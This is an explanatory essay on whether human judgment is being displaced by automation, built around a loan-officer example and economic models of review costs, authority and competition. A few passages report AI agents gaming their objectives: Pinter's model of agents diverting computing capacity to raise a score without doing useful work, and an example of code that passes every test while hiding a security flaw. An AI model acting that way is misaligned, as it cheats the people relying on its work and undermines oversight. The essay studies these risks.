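# Is the displacement of human judgment by automation inevitable, or can it be resisted?

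## What does it mean for human judgment to be displaced?

The displacement of human judgment is a lasting shift of decisions from people to a machine or a fixed rule. It can happen without anyone losing a job. A hospital can keep all its radiologists, for example, while software decides which scans they read first. Economists, engineers and philosophers of technology have long argued about what drives the shift and whether anyone can stop it. They disagree partly because the word "decide" covers several activities, and a machine can take over some of them while people keep the rest.

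Suppose a baker asks a bank for $20,000 to buy an oven. In the oldest arrangement, a loan officer reads her accounts, talks to her and decides whether to lend. At a second bank, the officer does the same but also sees a score, which software computes from the records of past borrowers to estimate her chance of repaying. The officer may rely on the score or ignore it. At a third bank, software compares the score with a cut-off and marks the application "approve" or "refuse", but an officer must sign before the outcome takes effect. At a fourth bank, the software makes the same comparison and sends the baker the decision, and no officer opens the file. Lenders have used versions of all four since statistical credit scoring spread in the twentieth century.

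### Prediction and judgment

A prediction is an estimate of something unknown, such as whether the baker will repay. Judgment is deciding what to do. *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) takes this distinction from decision theory, where prediction assigns probabilities to outcomes and judgment assigns values to their consequences.

The same three economists had already given the idea a formal statement. In the model of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, a decision maker picks an action $x$ from a set $X$. The payoff $u(x,\theta)$ depends on the action and on a state of the world $\theta$ that the decision maker cannot observe. A prediction is a signal $s$ that changes the probabilities of the possible states from $F(\theta)$ to $F(\theta \mid s)$. The best choice then solves

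$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s).$$

Textbooks usually take $u$ as given. Agrawal and his co-authors ask how people learn it, and they define judgment as the costly work of doing so. In their example of card fraud, a bank that knows whether a transaction is fraudulent also knows whether to approve it. A bank that is unsure has to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through.

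The baker's loan works the same way. Say the bank earns $2,000 if she repays and loses $8,000 if she defaults. Lending is better for the bank than refusing when her chance of repaying, $p$, satisfies $2{,}000p > 8{,}000(1-p)$, or $p > 0.8$. A score of 0.85 gives an expected gain of $500, so the bank lends. If a default would cost $12,000, the break-even point rises to about 0.857, and the bank refuses her even though the prediction hasn't changed. These figures leave out what the baker loses if she is refused, and a person has to judge whether $u$ should include it.

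Judgment can mean deciding what counts as a good outcome, but it can also mean discerning what a particular case requires. The officer may notice that the baker's one bad year coincided with roadworks outside her shop, which are now over. If the score has no field for roadworks, the software will treat her as an ordinary borrower with falling sales. Someone has to notice that a case is unusual before anyone can consider that in weighing outcomes.

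Automation keeps the weighing but loses the noticing, except where a designer foresaw a circumstance such as roadworks. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, point out that a fully automated system needs its judgment specified in advance. In their model, specifying judgment in advance multiplies its quality by a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the settings match what a person would have done on the spot. The bank's cut-off of 0.8 is an example of judgment specified in advance. Somebody at the bank once weighed defaults against lost customers, and the software applies the result to every later applicant.

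The 2019 model also assumes that only people can exercise judgment. That was a reasonable simplification for studying cheap prediction, but including it in a definition of judgment would make displacement impossible by definition. Judgment is better defined as an activity, without specifying who or what can carry it out.

### Formal and real authority

In organisational economics, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. At the bank where an officer signs, the rulebook gives the officer formal authority, but the officer may not have real authority.

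Their model has a superior and a subordinate who recommends projects. The superior can look into the projects too, at a cost. With probability $E$ she learns what she needs and picks her own favourite, worth $B$ to her. Otherwise she knows nothing, and if the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability $e$, she approves his proposal. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

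where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well his favourite project serves her and $g_P(E)$ is the cost of her own inquiry. Approving his proposal unread is her best move when she is uninformed, since a blind choice of her own could easily be worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it involves no laziness at all. She can reverse him at any time and has no grounds for doing so.

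In lending, the loan officer is the superior and the score is the subordinate. The software returns an answer for every file, so $e$ is 1. An officer who has time to study one file in ten decides the outcome of that one, and the software's recommendation stands in the other nine. Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. A bank manager can create either without changing the formal rules, by raising the quota from ten files a day to a hundred or by promising customers an answer in five minutes.

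The analogy is limited because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has interests of his own, and a credit score has none. Much of the real authority the officer loses therefore passes to other people, such as the vendor who chose the data and the committee that set the cut-off. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) similarly argues that when software acts on some cases and refers others to a person, changing the threshold for referral can change who decides in practice while the organisation chart stays the same. If the bank refers only scores between 0.7 and 0.9 to an officer, and then narrows the band to between 0.78 and 0.82, the officer no longer makes most of those decisions. Hill also distinguishes judgment from authorisation, which means committing an organisation to a course of action. An officer who signs a hundred files a day may be authorising loans while exercising judgment on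 very few of them.

A good machine can also weaken a person's real authority by giving them less reason to study the options. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, added an AI to Aghion and Tirole's model and asked who should have the final say. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI finds the best option for the employer, and $\beta$ the share of their ideal payoff that the employee gets from that option. With a simple quadratic disutility of effort, the employee puts in effort $1-\beta q$ when the employee has the final say and $1-q$ when the AI does. For $q = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, these are 0.6 and 0.2. Both fall as $q$ rises, so an officer who keeps the final say still studies the files less closely as the score improves. An employer who needs that effort may even prefer a less reliable AI. These results come from a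 model, and how far real officers behave this way is an empirical question.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators have terms for these arrangements. A human is *in the loop* when a person must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts without waiting for approval but a person watches and can step in. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can stop an individual decision. An *override* is a person's decision to depart from what the machine recommends.

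| How the bank handles the loan | Source of the prediction | Formal authority | Real authority | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer decides | Officer | Officer | Officer | No machine involved |
| Officer sees a score | Officer and software | Officer | Officer, to the extent that the officer does more than follow the score | Decides with advice |
| Score decides, officer signs | Software | Officer | Officer for the files actually studied; otherwise whoever set the score and cut-off | In the loop |
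| Score decides alone | Software | The bank, through its lending policy | Whoever set the score and cut-off | Out of the loop, or on it if a supervisor can intervene |

The loop terms describe a person's formal role, not how much influence the person has. A supervisor on the loop who studies odd patterns and freezes the system twice a year may affect more loans than an officer in the loop who signs whatever arrives. Being on the loop also helps only where someone can still undo the decision. A supervisor can stop a payment that has not gone out, but reversing a loan refusal after a month may be too late to save a baker's shop.

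The best measure of displacement is who has real authority over decisions. A bank can displace an officer's judgment even if the officer keeps the job and the right to refuse to sign.

### Default, inevitable, bad

Arguments about displacement usually involve some mix of three claims. The first is that displacement is the default, meaning that considerations of cost, speed and accuracy lead people to hand decisions to machines unless something stops them. The second is that displacement is inevitable, so nothing anyone does will prevent it. The third is that it is bad. Each could be true of the baker's bank while the others were false.

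Displacement can be the default without being inevitable or harmful. Suppose a credit score costs a few cents and a loan officer's afternoon costs $200, so banks drop the officers to save money. The legislature then requires an interview before any refusal, the banks comply, and the rule lasts. Suppose too that the scores had turned away fewer good borrowers than the officers did. The law would then have stopped a real trend that had not harmed applicants.

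Displacement could be inevitable without being the default if "default" refers to the pull of cost, speed and accuracy. On a looser reading, anything inevitable is also the default, because it happens even when nobody acts. Suppose customers gladly pay extra for a loan officer, so no bank has a commercial reason to switch, but an international rule that no government can repeal obliges every bank to lend by formula. Displacement is then unavoidable even though the market favours officers, and it might be harmless. The example is contrived because real arguments for inevitability seldom take this form. They are usually based on the claim that the default pull is too strong to resist, which requires the extra premise that laws, customers and professions cannot counteract it.

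Displacement could also do harm without any benefit. A bank manager might replace loan officers with scoring software because it looks modern, even though the officers were cheaper and made better loans. Bakers with unusual accounts would then be wrongly refused loans. No economic pressure caused the change, and the manager could remove the software next month.

People combine these claims in different ways. The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI agents, think full automation is inevitable and welcome. Writers who warn of gradual disempowerment think displacement is bad and will happen by default, but they hope to prevent it. Their thesis is that many small replacements of people by AI could end human influence over the economy, culture and the state. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* casts doubt on whether full automation is the default. In its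 model, a better tool makes the flexible person who uses it more valuable, so removing that person can become less attractive as the technology improves.

Others neither defend the existing human role nor give it up. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, accept that machines have passed human experts on many bounded tasks and want the human role "redesigned rather than defended", with people moving towards specifying and checking work. Hill does not assume that human judgment is intrinsically superior, since reviewers can be biased or overloaded, and so leaves open whether displacement is bad.

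### Why the question presses in late 2026

For most of the history of credit scoring, software produced a score and people did the rest of the work. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, can attempt much of that work too. It could collect the baker's accounts, write to ask her about the bad year and draft the recommendation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks such agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours of human software work with a 50% chance of success, though the 95% confidence interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, the figure had reached about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of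 Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The full title of METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

In the same update, the models did worse on work that no program can check automatically. METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). There is also a dispute over how well the benchmark applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths at an 80% success rate, extrapolated from METR's chart, with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and finds the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long.

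A loan officer takes a few hours to assess a small business loan. A task of that length is now well within an agent's reach by METR's measure, but may not be by Naam's. Either way, the bank has to decide whether to trust the agent to notice the roadworks, and how much to pay an officer to check.

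## Why does cost pressure move decisions from people to machines?

A bank can save money by letting software make its lending decisions, and more by not paying anyone to check them. At the earlier figures of $200 for an officer's afternoon and $8,000 for a default, the saving on officers covers 2.5 extra defaults in every hundred loans, so the software can be somewhat worse than the officer at picking borrowers and still cost less. Whether checking is worth the money depends on how often the software is wrong and who bears the loss.

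### When a reviewer is worth the money

Let $e$ be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, $L$ the firm's loss from each error, $q$ the share of errors that a reviewer catches and $r$ the cost of one review. Reviewing a case saves the firm $eqL$ on average, so the reviewer is worth paying when

$$eqL > r, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad e > \frac{r}{qL}.$$

Suppose it costs $5 to have a person review a machine's decision, the reviewer catches half of the errors, and each error costs the firm $1,000. The review saves more than it costs only if the machine errs in more than 1% of cases. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, a review saves $10 on average. If the vendor improves the machine until it errs in 0.5% of cases, the same review saves only $2.50, and the firm has a reason to stop paying for it, even though the reviewer would still catch half of the errors.

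A firm can hand decisions to a machine even if nobody there thinks it is better than a person. The machine only has to be good enough that its remaining errors cost the firm less than looking for them would.

Some of the loss may fall on other people. A baker whom the bank wrongly refuses may lose her shop, and that loss doesn't appear in the bank's accounts. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. If each error costs outsiders $4,000 on top of the firm's $1,000, the threshold for society as a whole is $5 divided by half of $5,000, or 0.2%. When the error rate is between 0.2% and 1%, the firm drops the reviewer even though society as a whole would be better off if it didn't.

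Suppose a firm handles 100,000 cases a year with an error rate of 0.5%. The machine makes 500 errors, and reviewers would catch 250 of them. Dropping the reviewers saves the firm $500,000 in pay and costs it $250,000 in errors, for a net gain of $250,000, while outsiders lose $1 million. The argument rests on only two assumptions, that errors hurt outsiders and that those outsiders cannot make the firm pay. A law that made the firm liable for the full $5,000 cost of each error would lower its threshold for dropping reviewers to society's.

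So far the reviewer has only corrected mistakes, but real reviewers also reverse decisions that were right. Let $f$ be the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and $M$ the loss each time. Review now pays when

$$eqL > r + (1-e)fM, \qquad \text{or} \qquad e > \frac{r + fM}{qL + fM}.$$

Suppose the reviewer overrides 1% of correct decisions, and each wrong override does as much damage as an uncorrected error, both to the firm and to outsiders.

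| Whose losses count | Threshold with no wrong overrides | Threshold with 1% wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's | 1% | 2.9% |
| The firm's and outsiders' | 0.2% | 2.2% |

Wrong overrides raise both thresholds and bring them much closer together. At an error rate of 0.5%, dropping this reviewer is now the right choice for both society and the firm. Even an unpaid reviewer would cost the firm money once the machine's error rate fell below about 2%. The externality argument supports keeping good reviewers, but how good real reviewers are is an empirical question.

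The formula also uses an average error rate, which can hide a group of cases where the machine errs much more often. Suppose it errs 4% of the time in a tenth of cases and about 0.1% of the time in the rest, for an average of about 0.5%. If the firm can identify the risky tenth, reviewing those cases saves $20 for every $5 spent, so it keeps a tenth of its reviewers. This is why firms often have people review cases within a certain band of scores instead of removing human review altogether. This works only for risks that show up in the data, and the baker's roadworks do not.

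### Keeping people attentive

In the threshold, $q$ is fixed for each reviewer, but people catch more errors when they look harder. In the model of Athey and colleagues, employees put in less effort as the AI improves, and the drop is largest when the AI has the final say, so an employer may prefer to leave the decision with the employee.

Let $E$ be the chance that the AI identifies the option the employer likes best, and give that option a value of 1. The employee learns what the options are worth with probability $h$, which is also the measure of effort, and then favours an option worth $\alpha$ to the employer. If the employee has the final say, the AI's suggestion is a fallback, and the employer expects

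$$h\alpha + (1-h)E, \qquad \text{with } h = 1-\beta E,$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the employee's ideal payoff that the AI's choice would bring. If the AI has the final say, the employee is the fallback, and the employer expects

$$E + (1-E)h\alpha, \qquad \text{with } h = 1-E.$$

These effort levels come from the quadratic effort cost used earlier. Setting $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.5$ gives the following payoffs to the employer.

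| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Employee has the final say | AI has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

When the AI finds the best option 40% or 60% of the time, the employer does better with the employee in charge, and better still with no AI at all. An AI that is right 60% of the time is a real help, but the employee relies on it and studies the options less, and the employer loses more from the reduced effort than it gains from the help. An employer who could choose any reliability up to 60% would choose zero, so a firm may want a worse AI than the one available.

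If AI keeps improving, the need to motivate people can only delay the handover of a decision, because it is no reason to keep the decision from a machine that is nearly always right. With these numbers, the AI should have the final say once its reliability passes two thirds, and the employer is better off with it than without it once its reliability reaches three quarters.

The result also requires that the employer cannot pay for effort directly. A bank that could observe how carefully an officer read each file could reward careful reading and wouldn't need to use authority as an incentive. The model also assumes that everyone knows how reliable the AI is, and that if the AI learns the options, it picks the one the employer wants.

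Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give a reason to doubt that last assumption. They compare the instructions developers give AI agents to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every circumstance, and conclude of the agents that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". If an agent sometimes pursues the wrong goal, the employer gains less from giving it authority, and the threshold at which a handover is worthwhile rises.

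Athey and her co-authors also considered an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes. An employer might want one because the employee works harder to avoid being stuck with its recommendation. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives the example of a hiring manager who prefers applicants who look like the manager. An unbiased AI would push such a manager to read every application to argue for a favourite. The firm gets more effort, but that effort goes into defending the bias the firm wanted to remove. Letting the AI overrule the manager would remove the bias but leave the manager unmotivated.

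In these examples the employer decides who has authority, but in practice the worker often decides, by pasting a task into an AI and sending on the answer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes at a constant rate as the probability of delegating rises, so the best choice is nearly always to always delegate or never delegate. A small change in costs can therefore move a worker from one to the other.

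Their illustrative figures show how this can hurt an employer. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, so unchecked delegation is worth 3.1 to the worker and doing the task by hand is worth 4.5 minus the effort it takes. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors, and so doesn't check, delegates once that effort exceeds 1.4. The employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears only 30% of the burden of effort. When the worker switches at that point, the employer's payoff drops from about 7.1 to 4.9. This requires no mistake or bias from the worker, only that the worker bears more of the effort and less of the consequences than the employer does.

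### Why checking may become the scarce resource

In the reviewer threshold, machines displace people because the error rate falls while the cost of a review stays the same. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of review will become the main constraint on the economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most kinds of mental work.) They describe keeping a human in the loop as unstable, because the process that makes AI cheap also erodes people's ability to check it.

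They begin with two costs. The cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S},$$

where $w$ is the expert's wage, $t$ the time before the truth about the outcome comes out and $S$ the expert's accumulated experience. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, whereas an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was worth backing. Experience lowers the cost because a seasoned expert can often foresee an outcome without waiting for it. Computing power doesn't appear in the formula.

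Suppose a person charges $50 for a task that would cost $100 to do by machine. The firm gives the task to the person. If computing power then grows tenfold, the machine's cost falls to $10 and the firm switches to it. Checking the machine's work still costs $25, but the firm will pay at most $20 for a check, so the work goes unchecked. That $20 limit plays the same role as $eqL$ in the reviewer threshold. Catalini and colleagues call the region where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the runaway risk zone.

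Experience then starts to shrink. People build it up by doing routine work and lose it over time. In the simplified version of the model it settles at

$$S^* = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{d},$$

where $T_m$ is the share of time people spend on work that machines can also learn to do, $T_{sim}$ is the share they spend practising in simulations, and $d$ is the rate at which experience fades. If $d$ is 0.1 and people spend half of their time on such work and none in simulations, $S^*$ is 5. If automation cuts the half to a fifth, $S^*$ falls to 2, and every check costs two and a half times as much. In the bank's terms, an officer learns to judge difficult files by reading hundreds of easy ones, and the easy ones go to the software first.

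Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. They point to a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the mechanism, but a fall in junior hiring is only the first step. The loss of expertise would show up years later, and whether people who work alongside AI lose skills is a separate question.

Experts who remain also help to replace themselves. When a loan officer overrides a refusal and records that roadworks caused the baker's bad year, the bank gains an example it can use to train the next version of the software. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. An officer who refuses to explain overrides gains little, because another officer will take the pay and supply the same knowledge. The next baker with roadworks outside her shop may well benefit from the new software, however. The codifier's curse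 is less firmly established than the rest of the model, since Catalini and colleagues describe it as an extension and leave it out of the core equations.

Firms can now have machines do many tasks cheaply, but paying people to check that work would cost too much. A firm will still use the machine if it expects to lose less from failures than it would spend on checking. Catalini and colleagues measure the resulting harm by multiplying the amount of AI work by the share that nobody checks and by how far that work departs from what people wanted. With 1,000 units of work, 40% unchecked and a departure of 5%, the harm is 20 units. If the amount of work grows tenfold and the unchecked share rises to 60%, the harm is 300 units. One of their examples is a program that passes every test but contains a deep security flaw. The firm gains immediately, and other people share the loss when someone finds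 the flaw.

A firm might instead pay for a second AI to check the first. That makes $r$ very small, but it may also make $q$ very small for the errors that matter. If both systems learned from similar data, the checker will tend to accept the first one's mistakes, so the firm will have little protection even though a high share of its work is verified.

Catalini and colleagues don't think this outcome is inevitable, and they name forces that could prevent it. Better monitoring tools could condense an AI's behaviour into signals that an expert can read quickly, which would reduce $t$. Simulated practice could give juniors the experience they no longer get at work, which would keep $S$ up. Developers could also build systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody is supervising them, which would limit the damage from unchecked work without making checks cheaper. Making firms liable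 for harm would make them willing to pay more for checks.

Part of this result follows from how Catalini and colleagues set up their model. They wrote the two formulas so that computing power lowers the cost of automation but not the cost of verification. They also count any check that a program can carry out, such as an automatic test of code, as part of doing the task, so the verification that remains is slow and human by definition. How much this matters depends on the size of that remainder, which could shrink even as AI does more if engineers keep turning expert checks into automatic ones. The link from automation to lost experience rests on the further assumption that people do less routine work as machines do more of it and that nothing replaces the practice.

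In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, by contrast, a better tool makes its flexible user more valuable. Catalini and colleagues reply that this advantage is temporary, because people's decisions keep supplying the data that machines need to become flexible. In their view, people will keep the work of checking and answering for results the longest. Which side is right depends on how quickly a bank's records can capture things like roadworks, and neither model includes an estimate of that.

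Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a reason to expect markets to correct part of the problem. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents that care partly about the firm's profit and partly about a score they can raise without doing useful work. When agents divert capacity towards the score, the amount of useful AI work falls, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then earns more profit, which gives agents more reason to return to it. This correction weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, because the loss reduces profits but not the agent's score.

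Pinter also finds that more verification doesn't necessarily make people better off. If every firm verifies more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable and agents have a stronger incentive to divert capacity. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central answers implied little diversion for now, but this is weak evidence because the values came from AI models. These results depend on agents placing some value on their owner's profit, because an agent that valued only its score would not respond to prices.

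### What happened when one company doubled its output

Programming is a good place to test the claim about verification because companies record who checked what. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI.

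They reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that AI increased output by a factor of between about 1.5 and the full 2.09. The lower figure comes from comparing developers who had adopted AI with colleagues in the same month. The constraint was reviewers' time, not money. The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Meanwhile, spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in under a year.

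| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval with no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

This is close to what Catalini and colleagues would expect. Producing code became cheap, human checking could not keep up, and the company sent the excess to machines. Because the total number of changes had tripled, the fall in the share reviewed by people from 89% to 68% implies roughly nine times as many changes that no person reviewed. But people were not reviewing less in absolute terms, since the same arithmetic implies that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two thirds.

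The expected harm didn't show up. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly across the company, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after an AI-written change went in.

The company may have been paying for reviews that caught little, in which case it was right to drop them. Or the AI reviewers may have been catching what people used to catch. Catalini et al. could answer that their theory concerns errors that stay hidden for a long time, whereas a revert records only an error that someone noticed soon enough to undo. He et al. make much the same point. Reverts don't capture undiscovered defects, incidents, or code that is hard to maintain, and the company may have used AI for its safer changes. The revert data rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. So the hidden debt remains a hypothesis,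 although the decline in human review at this company is well documented.

The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents a second set of pull requests in which the pattern is milder. Formal review by another person stayed at about 80% of changes with no detectable AI use. The share was typically lower for AI-assisted changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

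By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Some of the drop may reflect longer changes, since a reviewer who makes the same two comments on twice as much code halves the rate.

### What competition adds

A firm with comfortable profits can keep a reviewer who costs more than she saves. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $5 review saves the firm $2.50 on average, for a net cost of $2.50 a case. A bank manager might accept that for the sake of the applicants. But if a rival drops its reviewers and cuts its fees by $2.50, the manager has to match the price out of profit or lose customers. The exception is when customers can see the difference and will pay for it, but few borrowers know whether a person looked at their file.

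Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe another way competition pushes firms to automate too much. When a firm replaces workers with AI, it keeps the whole saving, but those workers are also customers, and their lost spending reduces the sales of every firm in the sector. With $N$ identical firms, each bears only $1/N$ of the loss in demand it causes.

Let $s$ be the saving from automating one task, $\ell$ the spending that the sector loses as a result, and $k$ a measure of how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Each firm automates a share of its tasks equal to

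$$\frac{s - \ell/N}{k}, \qquad \text{whereas joint profit is highest at} \qquad \frac{s-\ell}{k}.$$

Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so the saving, $s$, is $70. Workers recover 30% of the wages they lose and spend half of their income in the sector, so the sector loses $35 in spending, $\ell$, for each automated task. With ten firms and $k$ at $100, some automation benefits all the firms, but each automates 66.5% of its tasks, almost twice the 35% that would maximize their joint earnings.

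In a harsher case, the best amount of automation is none. Suppose AI costs $80 a task, so the saving is only $20, and tasks don't get harder to automate. A firm gains $16.50 by automating a task, whatever the others do, because it bears only $3.50 of the $35 in lost spending. When all ten firms do it, each ends up $15 worse off per task. Every firm can foresee this, but none can prevent it by holding back alone. An agreement among them would not last, because each would gain by breaking it.

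Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that better AI widens the gap, because each firm also hopes to take customers from its rivals. Of the six policies they examine, only a tax on each automated task closes it completely. In the example with ten firms and a $70 saving, the tax would be $31.50.

The result depends on displaced workers ending up poorer. If they moved to better-paid jobs, automation would add to demand, each firm would capture only a fraction of the gain, and firms would automate too little. The result also depends on workers spending a good part of their income on what the sector sells. That is plausible for a whole economy but much less so for one industry, since a bank's employees take out very few of its loans. The basic model also assumes that wages are fixed and that the owners of firms spend nothing in the sector. Relaxing those assumptions shrinks the gap but doesn't close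 it under values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider realistic.

Their model is about jobs, not decisions. Each automated task removes one worker, and the damage comes from that worker's lost pay. A bank that kept all its officers on full salary to sign whatever the software recommended would not reduce demand, even though the software would have almost entirely replaced their judgment. The paper mentions oversight only briefly, citing Bastani and Cachon's finding that paying people to supervise an AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable.

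A similar trap could still arise for decisions if firms shared something other than wages, perhaps a supply of trained reviewers. A bank that gives junior officers easy files to learn on pays the whole cost of training them, but its rivals can hire them afterwards. Each bank then has a reason to automate the easy files and hire its senior officers from elsewhere, which works only as long as some other bank is still training junior ones.

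## Do machines decide better than the people they replace?

Psychologists were testing formulas against experts decades before anyone could hand a decision to AI, and the formulas usually did at least as well. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of a statistical rule. The forecasts covered outcomes such as whether a student would complete training or a parolee would reoffend. In all but one study, the rule was about as accurate as the clinicians or more accurate.

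Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, explain that such studies compare two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses them with colleagues, while the mechanical method applies a fixed procedure such as an equation. The comparison is about how to combine information, not how to collect it, so the equation could include a loan officer's impression of the baker, expressed as a number.

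*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the largest comparison, a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas than novices did, and clinicians did relatively worse when the data included an interview.

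A 10% advantage is modest, but formulas are so cheap to run that even a tie favours them.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he broke his leg this morning. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, so you should ignore its prediction.

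People see too many "broken legs", the exceptional facts that make a formula's prediction wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions, 20 involve a real broken leg, and the formula is right in 80% of the other 980. An expert spots all 20 exceptions but also reverses the formula in 98 ordinary cases, one in ten. Catching the exceptions adds 20 correct answers, but the ordinary reversals turn about 78 right answers into wrong ones and only about 20 wrong answers into right ones. The expert therefore ends up with about 39 fewer correct predictions than the formula alone. To break even, the expert would have to reverse the formula in no more than 3.4% of ordinary cases.

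Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions to the formula. A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to depart from a formula, since anyone can confirm it and its effect on a person's evening plans is nearly certain. The roadworks outside the baker's shop are a weaker reason because, although they explain her bad year, the officer still has to guess how many of her customers will come back.

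### Bail decisions in New York

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of more than 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013 to train an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. This was the risk that judges were supposed to consider under state law. The algorithm used the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

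The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released then missed court. In a simulation, following the algorithm's ranking could either cut failures to appear by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% without increasing failures to appear.

These figures rely on missing outcomes, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The simulation fills the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who had similar files. This is misleading if judges jail people for good reasons that the file doesn't record, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom.

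Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, while cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 83 of every 100 defendants, strict judges release 70, and the algorithm chooses 13 of the 83 to jail. The outcomes of all 83 are on record, so researchers can count the failures among the remaining 70 and compare them with those among the strict judges' 70. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm chose better than the strict judges did. The test can show whom a lenient judge should have jailed, but not which of that judge's 17 jailed defendants could safely have been released, so the 42% figure depends more heavily on the filled-in outcomes.

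Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. If judges drew useful information from the courtroom, their decisions should have been better than the predicted ones, which were based on the case file alone. The predicted decisions were better, and the researchers infer that judges respond to noise as if it were signal.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

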